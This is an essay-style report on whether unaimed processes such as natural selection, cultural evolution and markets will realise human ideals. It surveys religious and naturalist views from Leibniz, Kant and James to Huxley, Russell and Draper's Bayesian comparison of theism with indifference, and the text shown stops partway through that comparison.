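# Whether natural processes that do not aim at human ideals will realise them, and what that means for projects that do

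## What does it mean to say that nature does not aim at human ideals?

Human ideals are states of affairs that people think ought to exist, such as justice, universal kindness, and a world without needless suffering. On the scientific account of human origins, natural selection and cultural change produced the people who hold these ideals, and most of them now also live under market competition. This report calls these processes unaimed because they do not produce results on account of those results being good. Whether unaimed processes will still bring about human ideals is a question in ethics, and partly in metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether any are true. Religious thinkers worked on this question long before naturalists did. The answer matters to anyone who founds a charity or writes a constitution and hopes its purpose will outlast them.

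In *To Asa Gray*, a letter of May 1860 to the American botanist, Darwin wrote that he could not believe a beneficent and omnipotent God had designed the Ichneumonidae, a family of wasps, so that their young would feed inside living caterpillars. *Mind Control*, a review of parasites that manipulate insects, describes how a *Glyptapanteles* wasp injects her eggs into a caterpillar, which recovers and goes on eating while the larvae feed on it from within. After two weeks, up to 80 larvae break out through its body and pupate, while one or two stay inside. The caterpillar then stops walking and feeding, stays beside the pupae and lashes its upper body at intruders. *Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators* reports experiments in which parasitised caterpillars drove off predators in 58% of encounters, compared with 15% for healthy ones. The parasitised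 caterpillars always died shortly after the adult wasps emerged.

Nobody knows whether a caterpillar feels any of this, but we know that a child with cancer suffers. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane returns to that case several times in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*. Such cases lead people to complain that nature is indifferent, and Kahane collects examples. Bertrand Russell wrote of omnipotent matter "blind to good and evil", and Richard Dawkins called nature "pitilessly indifferent".

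### Selection and cultural evolution

Natural selection needs only a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's version, in which individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so fewer of them starve. Their young tend to inherit the long legs, which become common over generations.

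A standard model makes the process exact. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a. Let p be the share of A in the population now, q the share of a, and p′ the share of A one generation later. Then

p′ = (w_D p² + w_H pq) / (w_D p² + 2w_H pq + w_R q²)

where w_D, w_H and w_R are the fitnesses (roughly, the relative numbers of offspring) of organisms with two copies of A, one copy and none. If A starts at 10% and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, its share rises to about 10.9% in one generation and passes half after about 24. The formula has no term for whether A is a good thing to have. A gene that made its bearers gentler would spread if gentleness raised their fitness and shrink if gentleness lowered it. Reproductive success is the selection criterion here, meaning the property that makes some variants persist or spread.

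Culture changes in a partly similar way. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as socially learned information, including beliefs, norms and institutional rules, and treats learning from others as a second system of inheritance alongside the genes. It is looser than genetic inheritance, since people learn from teachers and peers as well as from parents. People also copy selectively, and may imitate the prestigious, conform to the majority or prefer certain kinds of content. Copying the prestigious can start a race towards ever larger mansions, which Mesoudi compares to peacocks' tails. Social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolutionary theories partly because they thought these theories implied inevitable progress through fixed stages, which Mesoudi calls a misreading.

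People may adopt a norm because they judge it to be just. Where enough people do this, their judgements about value help determine which norms spread, so cultural evolution is less purely unaimed than natural selection. How much less depends on how often such judgements outweigh prestige and conformity, which the definition of cultural evolution does not specify. Markets raise the same issue, since profit determines which firms survive, but customers and founders sometimes have moral reasons for what they buy and build.

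### Four claims and the premises between them

The thought that nature does not aim at human ideals can mean any of four things.

1. Origin: human values came from processes that did not aim at them.
2. Indifference: those processes take no account of value.
3. Forecast: those processes are unlikely to realise human ideals.
4. Practice: whoever wants the ideals realised must work for them.

Each step from one of these claims to the next needs its own premise, though people readily go from the wasp to the duty to found a hospital as if it were all one thought.

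The step from origin to indifference needs the premise that nothing responsive to value, human or otherwise, lies behind the process (the *no-hidden-purpose* premise). Darwin did not take this step in his letter to Gray. He was inclined to think that everything resulted from "designed laws", with the details left to something like chance, though he added that the idea did not satisfy him. A designer might have chosen the laws behind natural selection for what they would eventually produce, and the purpose need not include human beings. LSE's *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?* defends as credible the view that the universe has a purpose and human beings do not matter to it. If that view is true, human values may well have come from processes that did not aim at them but that still serve something of value. Kahane grants the no-hidden-purpose premise at the outset, by assuming that there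 is no God. Someone who doesn't grant it can accept all of evolutionary biology without inferring indifference from origin.

The fact that nature is indifferent to human ideals does not by itself show that it will fail to realise them. Rivers concentrate gold because the grains are dense and settle where the current slows. The price of gold plays no part in this, yet a prospector does well to look in the river bed. A process that takes no account of value can still regularly deliver something valuable if the property it sorts by correlates with the valuable one. The forecast that ideals will go unrealised therefore needs a further premise of *misalignment*, that what the process favours does not correlate closely enough with what the ideals require, and that neither luck nor human effort will make up the difference. Whether this premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ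 between natural selection and markets, or between the ideal of abundance and the ideal of universal kindness. Most of the serious disagreement about whether ideals will be realised without being aimed at is about misalignment.

The practical conclusion, that people should work towards the ideals, does not follow from the forecast that they are unlikely to come about unaided either. Somebody who thinks human effort makes no difference could accept the forecast and resign herself to it. The missing premise is *leverage*, the claim that deliberate work raises the chance of the ideals enough to justify the effort. The practical conclusion can also hold without the forecast. A child who will probably recover still gets medicine because it improves her chances. Work towards an ideal can likewise be worthwhile when the ideal was fairly likely anyway, so refuting the forecast would leave much of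 the case for effort intact.

### What an indifferent universe lacks

Some philosophers take the complaint that nature is indifferent literally, to mean that it lacks certain attitudes. Trisel (2019), in *Why the Indifference of the Universe Is Irrelevant to Life’s Meaning*, distinguishes two such attitudes, concern for human beings and preferences about what they do. He concedes that the universe has neither, but thinks being angry about this is as misplaced as being angry at a friend for not answering when she is in a coma. He also doubts that concern would help. If the universe sympathised with the victims of a hurricane but could do nothing for them, he predicts, people would soon stop thinking about it. Preferences would not help either. If acts were right merely because the universe preferred them, something awful would be right if the universe happened to prefer it. If the universe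 preferred acts because they were already right, they would be right without its preference.

Kahane also thinks that concern alone would do little good, but he concludes instead that the complaint was never about concern. Nobody laments that the universe isn't left-handed, so the mere fact that it lacks concern for people does not explain the complaint. A benevolent alien civilisation that was already watching the Earth and grieving over every misfortune would hardly console anyone who rails at the child's cancer. People who make the complaint also think they are responding to something they can see around them, and cosmic sympathy that changed nothing would be invisible. Trisel's hurricane fits this diagnosis rather well, because his sympathetic universe is powerless to help the victims, and help is the one thing they would have wanted from it.

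On Kahane's reading, people can see a mismatch between the world and value. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who found no correspondence between the moral law and the laws of nature, and uses this idea to define value correspondence. A world has more of it the more that what happens there tends to be good. Value correspondence varies along several dimensions: how much of space and time it covers, how likely the good outcomes are, and how good they are. The world some theists believe in, where everything that happens is for the best, is at one extreme. The fine-tuning argument would establish a correspondence near the other extreme. It starts from the observation that life could arise only within a very narrow range of physical constants. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the universe allows valuable beings to appear somewhere at some time, and those beings might be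 miserable and soon extinct.

Worlds with the same amount of correspondence can differ in what explains it. Kahane distinguishes three explanations, which a child who does not die of cancer can illustrate. Under *grounded* correspondence, she is safe because her safety is good. Providence would work this way, and so would karma understood as an impersonal law. No mind is necessary, since according to axiarchism goodness itself drives the world. Under *dispositional* correspondence, she is safe because of causes that tend to keep children safe but can be explained without reference to goodness. An immune system that reliably destroys tumours would be an example, if it evolved because children with weaker ones seldom lived to have children. Under *de facto* correspondence, she keeps being lucky. Kahane imagines a child who escapes harm through one coincidence after another, and remarks that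 those who love her would be relieved but would still wish she had never been exposed to that "Russian roulette". They want causes that reliably prevent the harm. He suspects that they care much less whether goodness itself is behind those causes.

This makes the usual complaint too strong. Natural selection has some dispositional correspondence. Over time it has produced more living things and more complex ones, then beings capable of consciousness and pleasure, and later beings capable of knowledge, morality and love. These are the sort of thing that people take to be good in themselves. Kahane points out that this tendency is a high-level pattern on one planet, and that nobody knows whether it would recur elsewhere. The process also has inherent tendencies toward the bad, such as competition for scarce resources, which brings predation, starvation and early death. Many wild animals may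 have lives that contain more bad than good.

There are two further reasons to doubt how much the example can support. First, only creatures with minds can look back over the history of life, so they were bound to find a history that led to minds, however improbable it was. Second, most of what Kahane lists are capacities. The nervous systems that made pleasure possible also made pain possible, and a species that can love can also torture. Selection has produced beings capable of justice and kindness, which is a real step towards those ideals, but this is weak evidence that it tends to make such beings just or kind. Kahane says the remaining complaint is about horrific suffering that is undeserved and uncompensated, but he argues that it would still be a mistake to wish for a different universe.

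### Insignificance, meaninglessness and nihilism

The philosopher David Benatar, quoted by Trisel, calls human beings "insignificant specks" in a universe "utterly indifferent to us". The first charge is against human beings and the second is against the universe, and the two are in tension. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, takes significance to be a matter of how much attention something deserves, given everything else of value in view. The observable universe contains around 300 sextillion stars, but lifeless stars don't deserve concern, so their number alone doesn't make humanity insignificant. If there are no minds beyond the Earth, life here is immensely significant, since nothing else of value competes with it. The charge of indifference also presupposes that the child with cancer matters, because otherwise there would be nothing wrong with the universe being indifferent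 to her death.

Many lives could be meaningful even in a world where no ideal was ever realised on any scale. Trisel holds that people make their lives meaningful by engaging with real goods such as loving relationships, knowledge and achievement, all of which exist in an indifferent universe. Kahane accepts that such a universe may rule out some ways of leading a meaningful life, but adds that its resistance to human striving makes distinctive achievements possible.

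Nihilism, the view that nothing has value, is incompatible with the complaint that matter is blind to good and evil, because the complaint assumes that some things are good or evil. Without value, there is nothing for the world to be mismatched with. Kahane observes that nihilism would not even be a reason for despair, because if nothing matters, then neither does the truth of nihilism.

Much of this talk of value may seem to assume moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines this as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many philosophers add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny some part of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides them into three groups. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. On A. J. Ayer's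 version, to say that stealing money is wrong is to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, much as atheists regard claims about what God wants. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that they depend on people, as a diamond's price does but its carbon composition does not. None of these views amounts to relativism, the view that moral truth varies from one person or group to another. Even a non-objectivist may think that the same moral truths hold for everyone.

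Most of the four claims can be true whichever side of this dispute is right. An ideal is something that people think ought to exist, so an error theorist can ask how likely a world without needless suffering is, and can want one, while denying that it is a moral fact that such a world ought to exist. The exception is grounded correspondence, which requires a strong form of realism, since things can happen because they are good only if goodness is part of the fabric of the world. Kahane notes that even strong realism is not enough, because the facts about good and evil could be entirely objective and still have no influence on what happens.

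## Why have religious thinkers expected ideals to prevail?

Many religious traditions hold that good things happen, at least in the end, because they are good. Engelsberg Ideas' *What is the purpose of existence?*, a modern religious essay on evolution, lists Dharma, Rta and Tao among the names for a timeless principle of rightness behind the world. According to the essay, this belief gave people a sound reason to try to live well. It could also give them a reason to leave the realisation of ideals to God or the cosmos, and religious thinkers have disagreed about which conclusion follows.

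### Providence, karma and axiarchism

In the *Theodicy* (1710), the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz argued that God knows every possible world, wants the best one and has the power to create it, so the actual world must be the best possible. On this view, a child's cancer may be bad in itself, but God permits it because any world without it would have been worse as a whole. Kahane notes that some other theists deny that there is a best possible world, and some think that free will allows people to make the world worse than it might have been.

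Leibniz held that this is the best possible world, but he denied that trying to improve it is therefore pointless. He called that inference "lazy reason". A patient who is going to recover may recover because she sends for a doctor. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* he advised people to accept the past as God's will, but not to wait idly for the future. Nobody knows in advance what God has chosen, so people should work for the general good, which is their best guess about what he wants. This view gives people a reason to act, but it also means that a doctor who does all she can and still loses a child must believe that the death was for the best.

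Kahane doubts that an atheist should even wish for providence to be real, whatever the amount of pain in the world shows about whether it is. If a world that looked like this one had a benevolent governor, it would still contain the bubonic plague and child abuse, but there would be some reason that justified allowing them. Atheists typically think no reason could justify such things, so an atheist who wished for there to be one would be wishing for what Kahane calls an "upside-down moral order".

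In Hindu, Buddhist and Jain thought, karma means that people's deeds bring them good or bad fortune later, in this life or another. This can happen without anyone governing the process, though some Hindu schools hold that God distributes the results. Karma guarantees less than providence does, because it secures a kind of justice but not universal kindness or an end to suffering. If everyone were cruel, karma working as it should would fill the world with suffering.

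Karma can also seem to make present effort futile, if everything that happens to people results from what they did before. In the *Tittha Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha rejects that version of karma, along with the views that a creator causes everything people experience and that their experiences have no cause. He objects to all three because people who believed them would have no motive to work out what they should and shouldn't do. In his view, then, past deeds can explain only part of what someone experiences now.

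In *Value and Existence* (1979), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie defends *axiarchism*, the view that the world exists because it is good that it should. He asks why there is anything at all. Any existing thing offered as the explanation would itself need explaining. But even if nothing existed, Leslie thinks, it would still be true that a good world ought to exist, and this ethical requirement might itself create one. J. L. Mackie replied in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that there is no good reason to think values have this power. Hospitals exist because it is good that they should only in the sense that people saw that it was good and built them. Even if axiarchism is true, children get cancer in this world, so the view by itself gives little reason to expect that human ideals will be realised here.

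More recent religious writers have looked for the moral order in evolution itself. Engelsberg Ideas draws on the Jesuit geologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who held that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, and on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the universe aims at beauty, meaning a harmony of contrasts. The essay counts a process as purposeful if it is oriented towards something valuable. It concludes that the universe appears to have a purpose, since consciousness is valuable and evolution has produced more and more of it. But by this definition, a river that concentrates gold would also be purposeful. The essay's evidence fits dispositional correspondence just as well, and does little to show whether consciousness arose because it was good.

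### Traditions without a moral order in nature

A world can be full of minds and purposes and still be indifferent to people. Kahane gives the example of the Greek gods, who cared mostly about themselves. At the end of Sophocles' *The Women of Trachis*, Heracles is still alive and in agony, and the last lines describe the gods' "great indifference".

Gnostic writers in the first centuries CE had a low opinion of the world's maker. In the *Apocryphon of John*, the material world is the work of an ignorant lesser being who believes he is the only God, while human beings have something in them from a higher realm. Their ideals are real but belong to that realm. By learning where they came from, people can escape the world rather than repair it.

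The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, saw Heaven's impartiality as a reason to work harder. His *Discourse on Heaven* argues that Heaven can't have made the difference between the sage king Yu's orderly reign and the tyrant Jie's chaotic one, because the sun, moon and seasons were the same under both. Xunzi says much the same about praying for rain, since it sometimes rains after people pray and sometimes when nobody has. He holds that a state that farms well and spends carefully will get through floods and droughts, and that people would do better to make use of the seasons than to admire Heaven. Believers in the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that Heaven withdraws its support from bad rulers, could reply that Jie did eventually lose his throne, but on Xunzi's view misrule is enough to explain that.

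Chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* starts from a similar premise. It says that heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, which worshippers honoured during a ritual and threw away afterwards. The sage treats the people the same way. On a common reading, this means that the sage has no favourites and interferes as little as possible. The passage fits poorly with the Engelsberg essay's inclusion of the Tao among principles of cosmic rightness. It also shows that similar views of Heaven can lead to different practical advice. Xunzi thought deliberate government could produce an order that nature would not, whereas the *Daodejing* recommends doing less, because meddling tends to make things worse.

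### Kant's practical argument

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that people who take morality seriously must assume a moral order in nature, though he doesn't claim to observe one. His "highest good" is a world in which people are virtuous and each is happy in proportion to her virtue.

1. The moral law requires people to promote the highest good.
2. It can require them to promote only what is possible.
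3. So the highest good is possible.
4. Nature gives no ground for expecting happiness to match virtue.
5. Only a cause of nature that acts with intelligence and a moral will could make them match.
6. So whoever accepts the duty must also assume that such a cause, namely God, exists.

The argument for the claim about nature is that results depend on knowing how the world works and having the power to use that knowledge, and a good will supplies neither. An honest farmer's crops can fail as easily as a dishonest one's. Two ancient schools had treated virtue and happiness as the same thing. The Stoics held that happiness is just the consciousness of one's own virtue, and the Epicureans that virtue is just the right way of pursuing happiness. Kant replies that virtue and happiness are different things, and that the Stoics could have learned this from "the voice of their own nature".

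Kant holds that the moral law binds people whether or not God exists, and that nobody has a duty to believe in God. He calls this belief a "pure rational faith", which adds nothing to theoretical knowledge. He also thinks that in this world people cannot reach the happiness they deserve, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not predict historical events such as a return of slavery.

The inference from the duty to promote the highest good to its possibility also has a problem. Kant himself writes that duty covers "only the endeavour" to realise and promote it. A duty to promote something requires that one can make progress towards it, but not that anyone can complete it. A doctor can have a duty to fight malaria in her district even if she is sure that she will never see the last case. A judge who frees an innocent prisoner brings happiness slightly closer to desert, and he needn't believe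 that the two will ever match exactly. Such progress is possible in nature. Kant denies a *necessary* connection between virtue and happiness, but progress requires only that people can sometimes connect the two.

Kant could answer that the duty is more demanding than this. The moral law also requires him to make the highest good "the ultimate object of all my conduct", and perhaps nobody can sincerely aim at something she thinks is impossible. I doubt this is true of ideals. A cartographer can aim at a perfectly accurate map while knowing that some errors will remain, and she can still use that aim to decide which corrections to make.

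Kant's own treatment of virtue makes the reply harder to defend. He thinks no finite being can ever achieve perfect virtue, or holiness, so he makes endless progress towards it the real object of the will. He then postulates immortality so that this progress can continue for ever, and adds that God sees the endless series as a complete whole. But if approaching the ideal is good enough for virtue, it is unclear why it should not be good enough for happiness. Without some further reason, morality requires people to assume only that their efforts are not futile, and plenty of atheists believe that.

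### Balfour and the authority of ideals

Arthur Balfour, later British prime minister, argues in *Naturalism and Ethics* (1895) that people may not go on caring about morality if they stop believing it comes from God. He allows that the content of the moral law might stay the same. But he claims that a moral code works only if people revere it, and that their reverence depends partly on where they think it came from.

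According to naturalism, as Balfour describes it, conscience exists because altruism helped families and tribes to survive. It has the same kind of origin as the instinct that makes a worker ant labour for offspring that are not its own. Balfour thinks that a naturalist should find the moral law ingenious, like the protective blotches on a beetle's back, rather than sublime, like the starry heavens to which Kant compared it. He also imagines that evolution had made courage and self-sacrifice the old, deep-rooted instincts, and greed and cowardice the qualities that society had come to need. Preachers would then warn their congregations against excessive self-sacrifice. Debunking arguments address the separate question of whether such an origin makes moral beliefs less likely to be true.

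Balfour's other complaint is that naturalism makes the goal of moral effort too small. People want to serve something universal and lasting, but the sun will grow dim and the human race will die out. Nothing will then be "better or be worse" for anything that people did. Balfour is right about the end state, but it doesn't follow that their work never made anything better, since a child who recovers from cancer still gets to live her life.

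The psychological claim is a prediction, and Balfour offers little evidence for it. He thinks that the more thoroughly people absorb naturalism, the more certainly their moral feelings will "languish or die". But he concedes that people are very good at ignoring the consequences of their theories, and that they may long keep the feelings they learned as children. Engelsberg Ideas makes much the same prediction more than a century later, and attributes secular people's efforts at justice and compassion at least partly to inherited religious traditions. The prediction is hard to test if all secular good works, such as hospitals, are counted as a legacy of religion.

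### James: a guarantee or a fighting chance

The American philosopher William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), asks what practical difference it makes whether a belief is true. His third lecture, *Some Metaphysical Problems Pragmatically Considered*, applies this test to God. James thinks that if the world ended now, and a theist and a materialist could explain its history equally well, it would make no practical difference which of them was right. He compares this to a finished play, which is not improved by the discovery that its author was a genius.

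Materialists and theists can expect different things from the future. James quotes Balfour's description of the dead earth as the materialist's forecast, in which the forces that produced human ideals eventually destroy them all. If there is a God, the world may still burn up or freeze, but God will remember the old ideals and bring them "elsewhere to fruition". In practice, theism therefore means a guarantee that the ideal order lasts. Believers can also take what James calls moral holidays, when they stop worrying and trust that things are in good hands.

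James adds that matter would do just as well as God if its laws were bound to lead the world ever nearer to perfection. Like Kahane, he thinks that reliable protection matters more to people than its source. For the same reason, he thinks that people need to know what the designer wants, and that the bare word "design" is almost worthless. A woodpecker's beak is well suited to extracting grubs, but to the grub it would suggest a diabolical designer.

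In the last lecture, James gives up the guarantee. He defines optimism as the view that the world's salvation is inevitable, and pessimism as the view that it is impossible. His own view, *meliorism*, is that salvation is possible and becomes more probable as more of its conditions are in place. He lets readers take "salvation" to mean whatever they like, and counts each ideal that somebody achieves as part of it. His example of this kind of possibility is a chicken, which is a real possibility when there is an egg and no skunk nearby, and a better one when a hen is sitting on the egg. People who work for an ideal are likewise among the conditions for achieving it.

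James then imagines the world's author offering people a place in a world "not certain to be saved", whose salvation depends on each agent doing its "level best". He thinks most people would accept. Those who are exhausted or broken might not, and he admits that only a guarantee that the world will be saved will console them. He himself is willing to accept "real losses and real losers". He says that Hindus and Buddhists are "simply afraid" of more experience and want safety from it. That is hard to reconcile with the *Tittha Sutta*, in which the Buddha objects to certain doctrines because they would stop people from trying.

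If perfection in James's offer requires every agent to do its best, it will not happen, because some won't. Meliorism is more plausible in the piecemeal form, in which each achievement counts even if others fail. The last lecture is also in tension with the third, where James took the practical meaning of theism to be a guarantee. The God of the last lecture is only "one helper" among many and can't provide one. Belief in such a God presumably means expecting better odds. James bases that expectation on religious experience and on how well the belief works in people's lives. But a belief can steady the person who holds it and still be wrong about how likely her ideals are to survive.

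### Dewey's God without a guarantee

John Dewey, another American pragmatist, also does without the helper. In *A Common Faith* (1934) he defines God as the "unity of all ideal ends arousing us to desire and action" (quoted in Philocrites, *The Religious Availability of John Dewey's God*, 1997). He also defines God as the "active relation between ideal and actual" (quoted in Hauptli, *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's A Common Faith*, 2026), and neither definition describes a being that could answer a prayer.

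Dewey compares ideals to inventions. The materials, energy and human skill needed for George Stephenson's locomotive existed before he built it, but somebody had to imagine them in a new arrangement. Ideals such as justice also begin as imagined rearrangements of things that people already know, in this case from love, friendship and shared work. They do not already exist in some higher realm, but they are more than fantasies, because forces in nature and society support them and action brings them closer to existence. Dewey thinks that religions projected the values of ordinary human relationships into a supernatural realm "for safe-keeping".

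In his view, this did harm because people have waited for an outside power to improve life and never made full use of their own powers. He compares the effect on social problems to the way appeals to the supernatural once held back physics. He thinks people should instead look after the values they inherited, correct and extend them, and pass them on in a more secure form.

Dewey and Balfour thus make nearly opposite predictions about what happens when people stop expecting help from beyond nature. Balfour expects their moral commitment to weaken, and Dewey expects their efforts to grow. Neither has much evidence, and the effect probably depends on what kind of help people were expecting. Kant describes Christian morality as offering the hope that, if people do everything in their power, what lies beyond it will come to their aid. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to try, much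 stronger than someone who believes that all will be well whatever she does.

Philocrites asks whether Dewey's God is available for religious purposes. It is not available for the purpose James identified in his third lecture, because it guarantees nothing about the future that a naturalist would deny. It may still allow something like a moral holiday. Hauptli includes Dewey's account of a blissful experience as a young schoolteacher, which gave him the sense that "everything that's here is here and you can just lie back on it". But Dewey did not infer from this that the ideals were safe. He says some forces in the world threaten the goods people already have, and claims only that conditions would improve if people put their desire and effort behind natural ends.

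## What did scientific naturalism put in the place of a moral order?

Dewey could do without a divine helper partly because earlier writers had described a world without one. Their main argument is older than Darwin's theory. David Hume gave it to Philo, the sceptic in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, which was published posthumously in 1779, according to Hume Texts Online.

### Hume's indifferent cause and Mill's bad example

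In Part XI, Cleanthes, who believes in a designer, suggests that God is very good but has limited power, and accepted some evils to avoid worse ones. Philo asks him to imagine a house in which every room is uncomfortable. The architect might prove that moving any one door would make things worse, but visitors would still blame him, because a skilled and well-meaning architect would have planned the whole house differently. Philo accepts that someone who already had solid proof of God's goodness could keep her belief despite all the world's misery, but he argues that people who have to judge God by the world alone have no grounds for thinking him good.

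Philo traces most suffering to four features of the world, none of which looks necessary to him. Pain drives animals to look after themselves, though a drop in pleasure might have worked as well. General laws run without exceptions, though one higher wave could have drowned Caesar and perhaps restored liberty to much of mankind. Animals get barely enough strength and skill to survive. Useful things such as rain and anger often go to excess. When Philo describes how little animals are given, he says that no species is known to have died out. Palaeontologists have since learned that nearly all of them have, so animals are even less well equipped to survive than he thought.

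Philo then lists four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe. They might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of the two, or neither. He thinks that the world's mixture of good and ill can't prove either of the first two, and that the laws of nature are too uniform to come from opposing good and malicious powers. He therefore finds the last hypothesis "by far the most probable", and concludes that the source of all things has "no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

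Philo's argument is too quick. Mixed evidence may fail to prove that the cause is good without making a good cause unlikely, and two hostile powers might have agreed on a single set of laws. To rank the hypotheses, Philo needs to say how likely the world's particular mixture of pleasure and pain would be under each one, and he never quite does.

In *On Nature*, an essay written in the 1850s and published posthumously in 1874, John Stuart Mill asked whether people should take nature as a guide. He thought that those who recommend following nature confuse two meanings of the word. In one sense, nature is everything that exists and happens, including everything people do. A man crossing a narrow bridge obeys the laws of nature whether he keeps his balance or falls in the river, so telling him to follow nature gives him no guidance. Mill thought it better to advise people to *study* nature and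 use one of its laws to counteract another.

In the other sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. Following nature would then be irrational, because people act to change what would otherwise happen. Even digging or wearing clothes departs from nature in this sense. Following nature would also be immoral. Anyone who took it as a model would be "the wickedest of men", because nature kills every living thing, often after long torture, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million people.

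Defenders of nature may say that these horrors serve wise ends. Mill replies that nobody thinks people should pursue those ends by starving a million of their neighbours. He also doubts that anyone really believes they do serve such ends, because if plagues and storms were a benevolent God's indispensable tools, it would be impious to drain a marsh or put up an umbrella.

Mill applies the same argument to human nature. He thinks courage is a victory over fear, which is much more natural. He accepts that sympathy is natural, but he says that without education it stays within a small circle, and people can be very kind to those they love and grossly unjust to everyone else. If he is right, each generation has to be taught universal kindness. The only religious account of nature he finds consistent with the facts is that a good God lacks the power to do better and needs human help. Cleanthes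 proposed roughly the same thing, and James's God is a similar helper.

### Huxley's garden

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, used evolution to argue for Mill's conclusion in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best adapted to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants there might be lichens. Evolution can explain how people came to have both kind and cruel tendencies but gives them no reason to prefer the kind ones, since the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the cosmic process, by which he meant chiefly the struggle for existence.

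Huxley's garden comes from the *Prolegomena* he added in 1894. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch of wild downland near his house and filled it with plants that could never have survived outside it. In the wild, the plants that suit the conditions survive, whereas a gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants she wants and limits their numbers so that they needn't compete. If she stops work, the wall crumbles and the weeds return. Huxley thought a society has to maintain its ethical life in much the same way, except that it shouldn't remove its failures as a gardener does. He thought nobody was wise enough to pick out the human failures, and that a society willing to destroy them would lose the sympathy that holds it together.

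Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought Huxley had described nature wrongly. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he reported that he had looked in Siberia and Manchuria for bitter competition between animals of the same species and had seldom found it. The animals struggled mostly against snow and cold, and species whose members helped each other did better. Kropotkin granted that competition exists, but he considered mutual aid at least as important in evolution and traced human morality to it. His account corrects Huxley's, but cooperation among animals meets human ideals only in part. Mill's worry about sympathy also applies to wolves that cooperate in order to kill, and to ants that feed their nestmates and make war on other nests.

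Dewey objected, in an 1898 article also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that the gardener is part of nature. She brings in water and plants that occur elsewhere, so she is using one part of nature to change another. Human beings have to be fit for an environment that includes laws, schools and other people's expectations, not for a wilderness, and a man who cheats everyone he meets is badly adapted to that environment. Dewey therefore saw no general conflict between being fit and being good.

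Huxley would have accepted the point about the gardener. In a note to his lecture, he wrote that the ethical process is strictly part of the cosmic one, as the governor is part of a steam engine. The point also doesn't change the forecast, because the weeds are natural too and will still return if the gardener stops work. Dewey's claim about the social environment matters more. If cheats do badly, then selection itself has begun to favour honesty, and society needs to do less to suppress cheating. But a social environment can also favour vices, as a tyrant's court favours flatterers and informers.

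### Ideals in an alien world

Bertrand Russell had much less hope that people could improve the world. *A Free Man's Worship* (1903) asks how human ideals can find a home in a world that arose without foresight, and where everything people have achieved will perish with the solar system. He concludes that people can build only on "the firm foundation of unyielding despair".

Russell starts from the fact that blind matter has produced beings who can understand what it does and condemn it. He thinks their worst mistake would be to worship power because it wins. They should stop expecting the world to satisfy their private desires but keep their reverence for goodness, even if they find goodness only in their own thoughts. Ideals can then survive in the minds of the people who hold them. Because their survival there doesn't depend on what happens in the world, they would last even if no child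 ever recovered from cancer, but it also does little to help a child who has it. Russell later wrote that he had become less sure that good and evil are objective. Most of his advice still holds if they are not, since someone can refuse to worship power because of her own values.

A century later, the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked this division between people and the world in *Purpose, Meaning & Darwinism*. Dawkins had written that the universe contains no purpose, no evil and no good. Midgley replied that it contains living things, and that for any living thing, some conditions are good and others bad. She argued that it also contains purposes, since a fox in a trap is trying to get out, as a person would, and a seed that germinates under a paving stone grows round it or lifts it. She compared these facts to aerodynamics. Nothing had aeronautical properties until something flew, but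 from then on those properties were real and natural.

This shows that Dawkins overstated his case, and it helps to explain how beings with ideals could belong in nature. But the wasp larvae inside a caterpillar have needs too, and what is good for them kills the caterpillar. A world full of competing purposes may fit human ideals as badly as Russell's world of blind matter does. Midgley herself says that people needn't think the world was designed for their benefit.

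### Draper's comparison

In *Pain and Pleasure* (1989), the American philosopher Paul Draper supplied the step that Philo had left out. He compares theism (T) with what he calls the hypothesis of indifference (HI), that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from benevolent or malevolent actions by nonhuman persons. Let O be everything someone knows, from observation and testimony, about when people and animals feel pain and pleasure. By Bayes' theorem,

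P(HI | O) / P(T | O) = [P(HI) / P(T)] × [P(O | HI) / P(O | T)]

The left side compares the two hypotheses given O. The first bracket compares them without O, and the second compares how strongly each would lead us to expect O. Draper argues that the second bracket is much greater than 1, but doesn't give a number. If it were 5, someone who had found the two hypotheses equally likely should now find indifference five times as likely as theism, while someone who had thought theism five times as likely should now be undecided. Philo's believer, who has an independent proof, could therefore still accept theism.

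To estimate the second bracket, Draper divides O into three parts.

- O₁: moral agents feel pain and pleasure that is known to be biologically useful.
- O₂: other sentient creatures do too.
- O₃: sentient creatures also feel pain and pleasure that is not known to be useful.

For either hypothesis h, the probability of the whole is then

P(O | h) = P(O₁ | h) × P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(O₃ | h, O₁, O₂)

Eyes and hearts help animals to survive and reproduce. If nobody arranged animal life for good or ill, we would expect pain and pleasure to do the same, as thirst and the pain of a burnt hand do. A good God could also make pain useful, but he wouldn't need it to keep animals alive. Since pain is bad for whoever feels it, he would use it only if he had a moral reason to, and we have much less basis for predicting that his moral reasons would coincide so closely with what helps people and animals reproduce.

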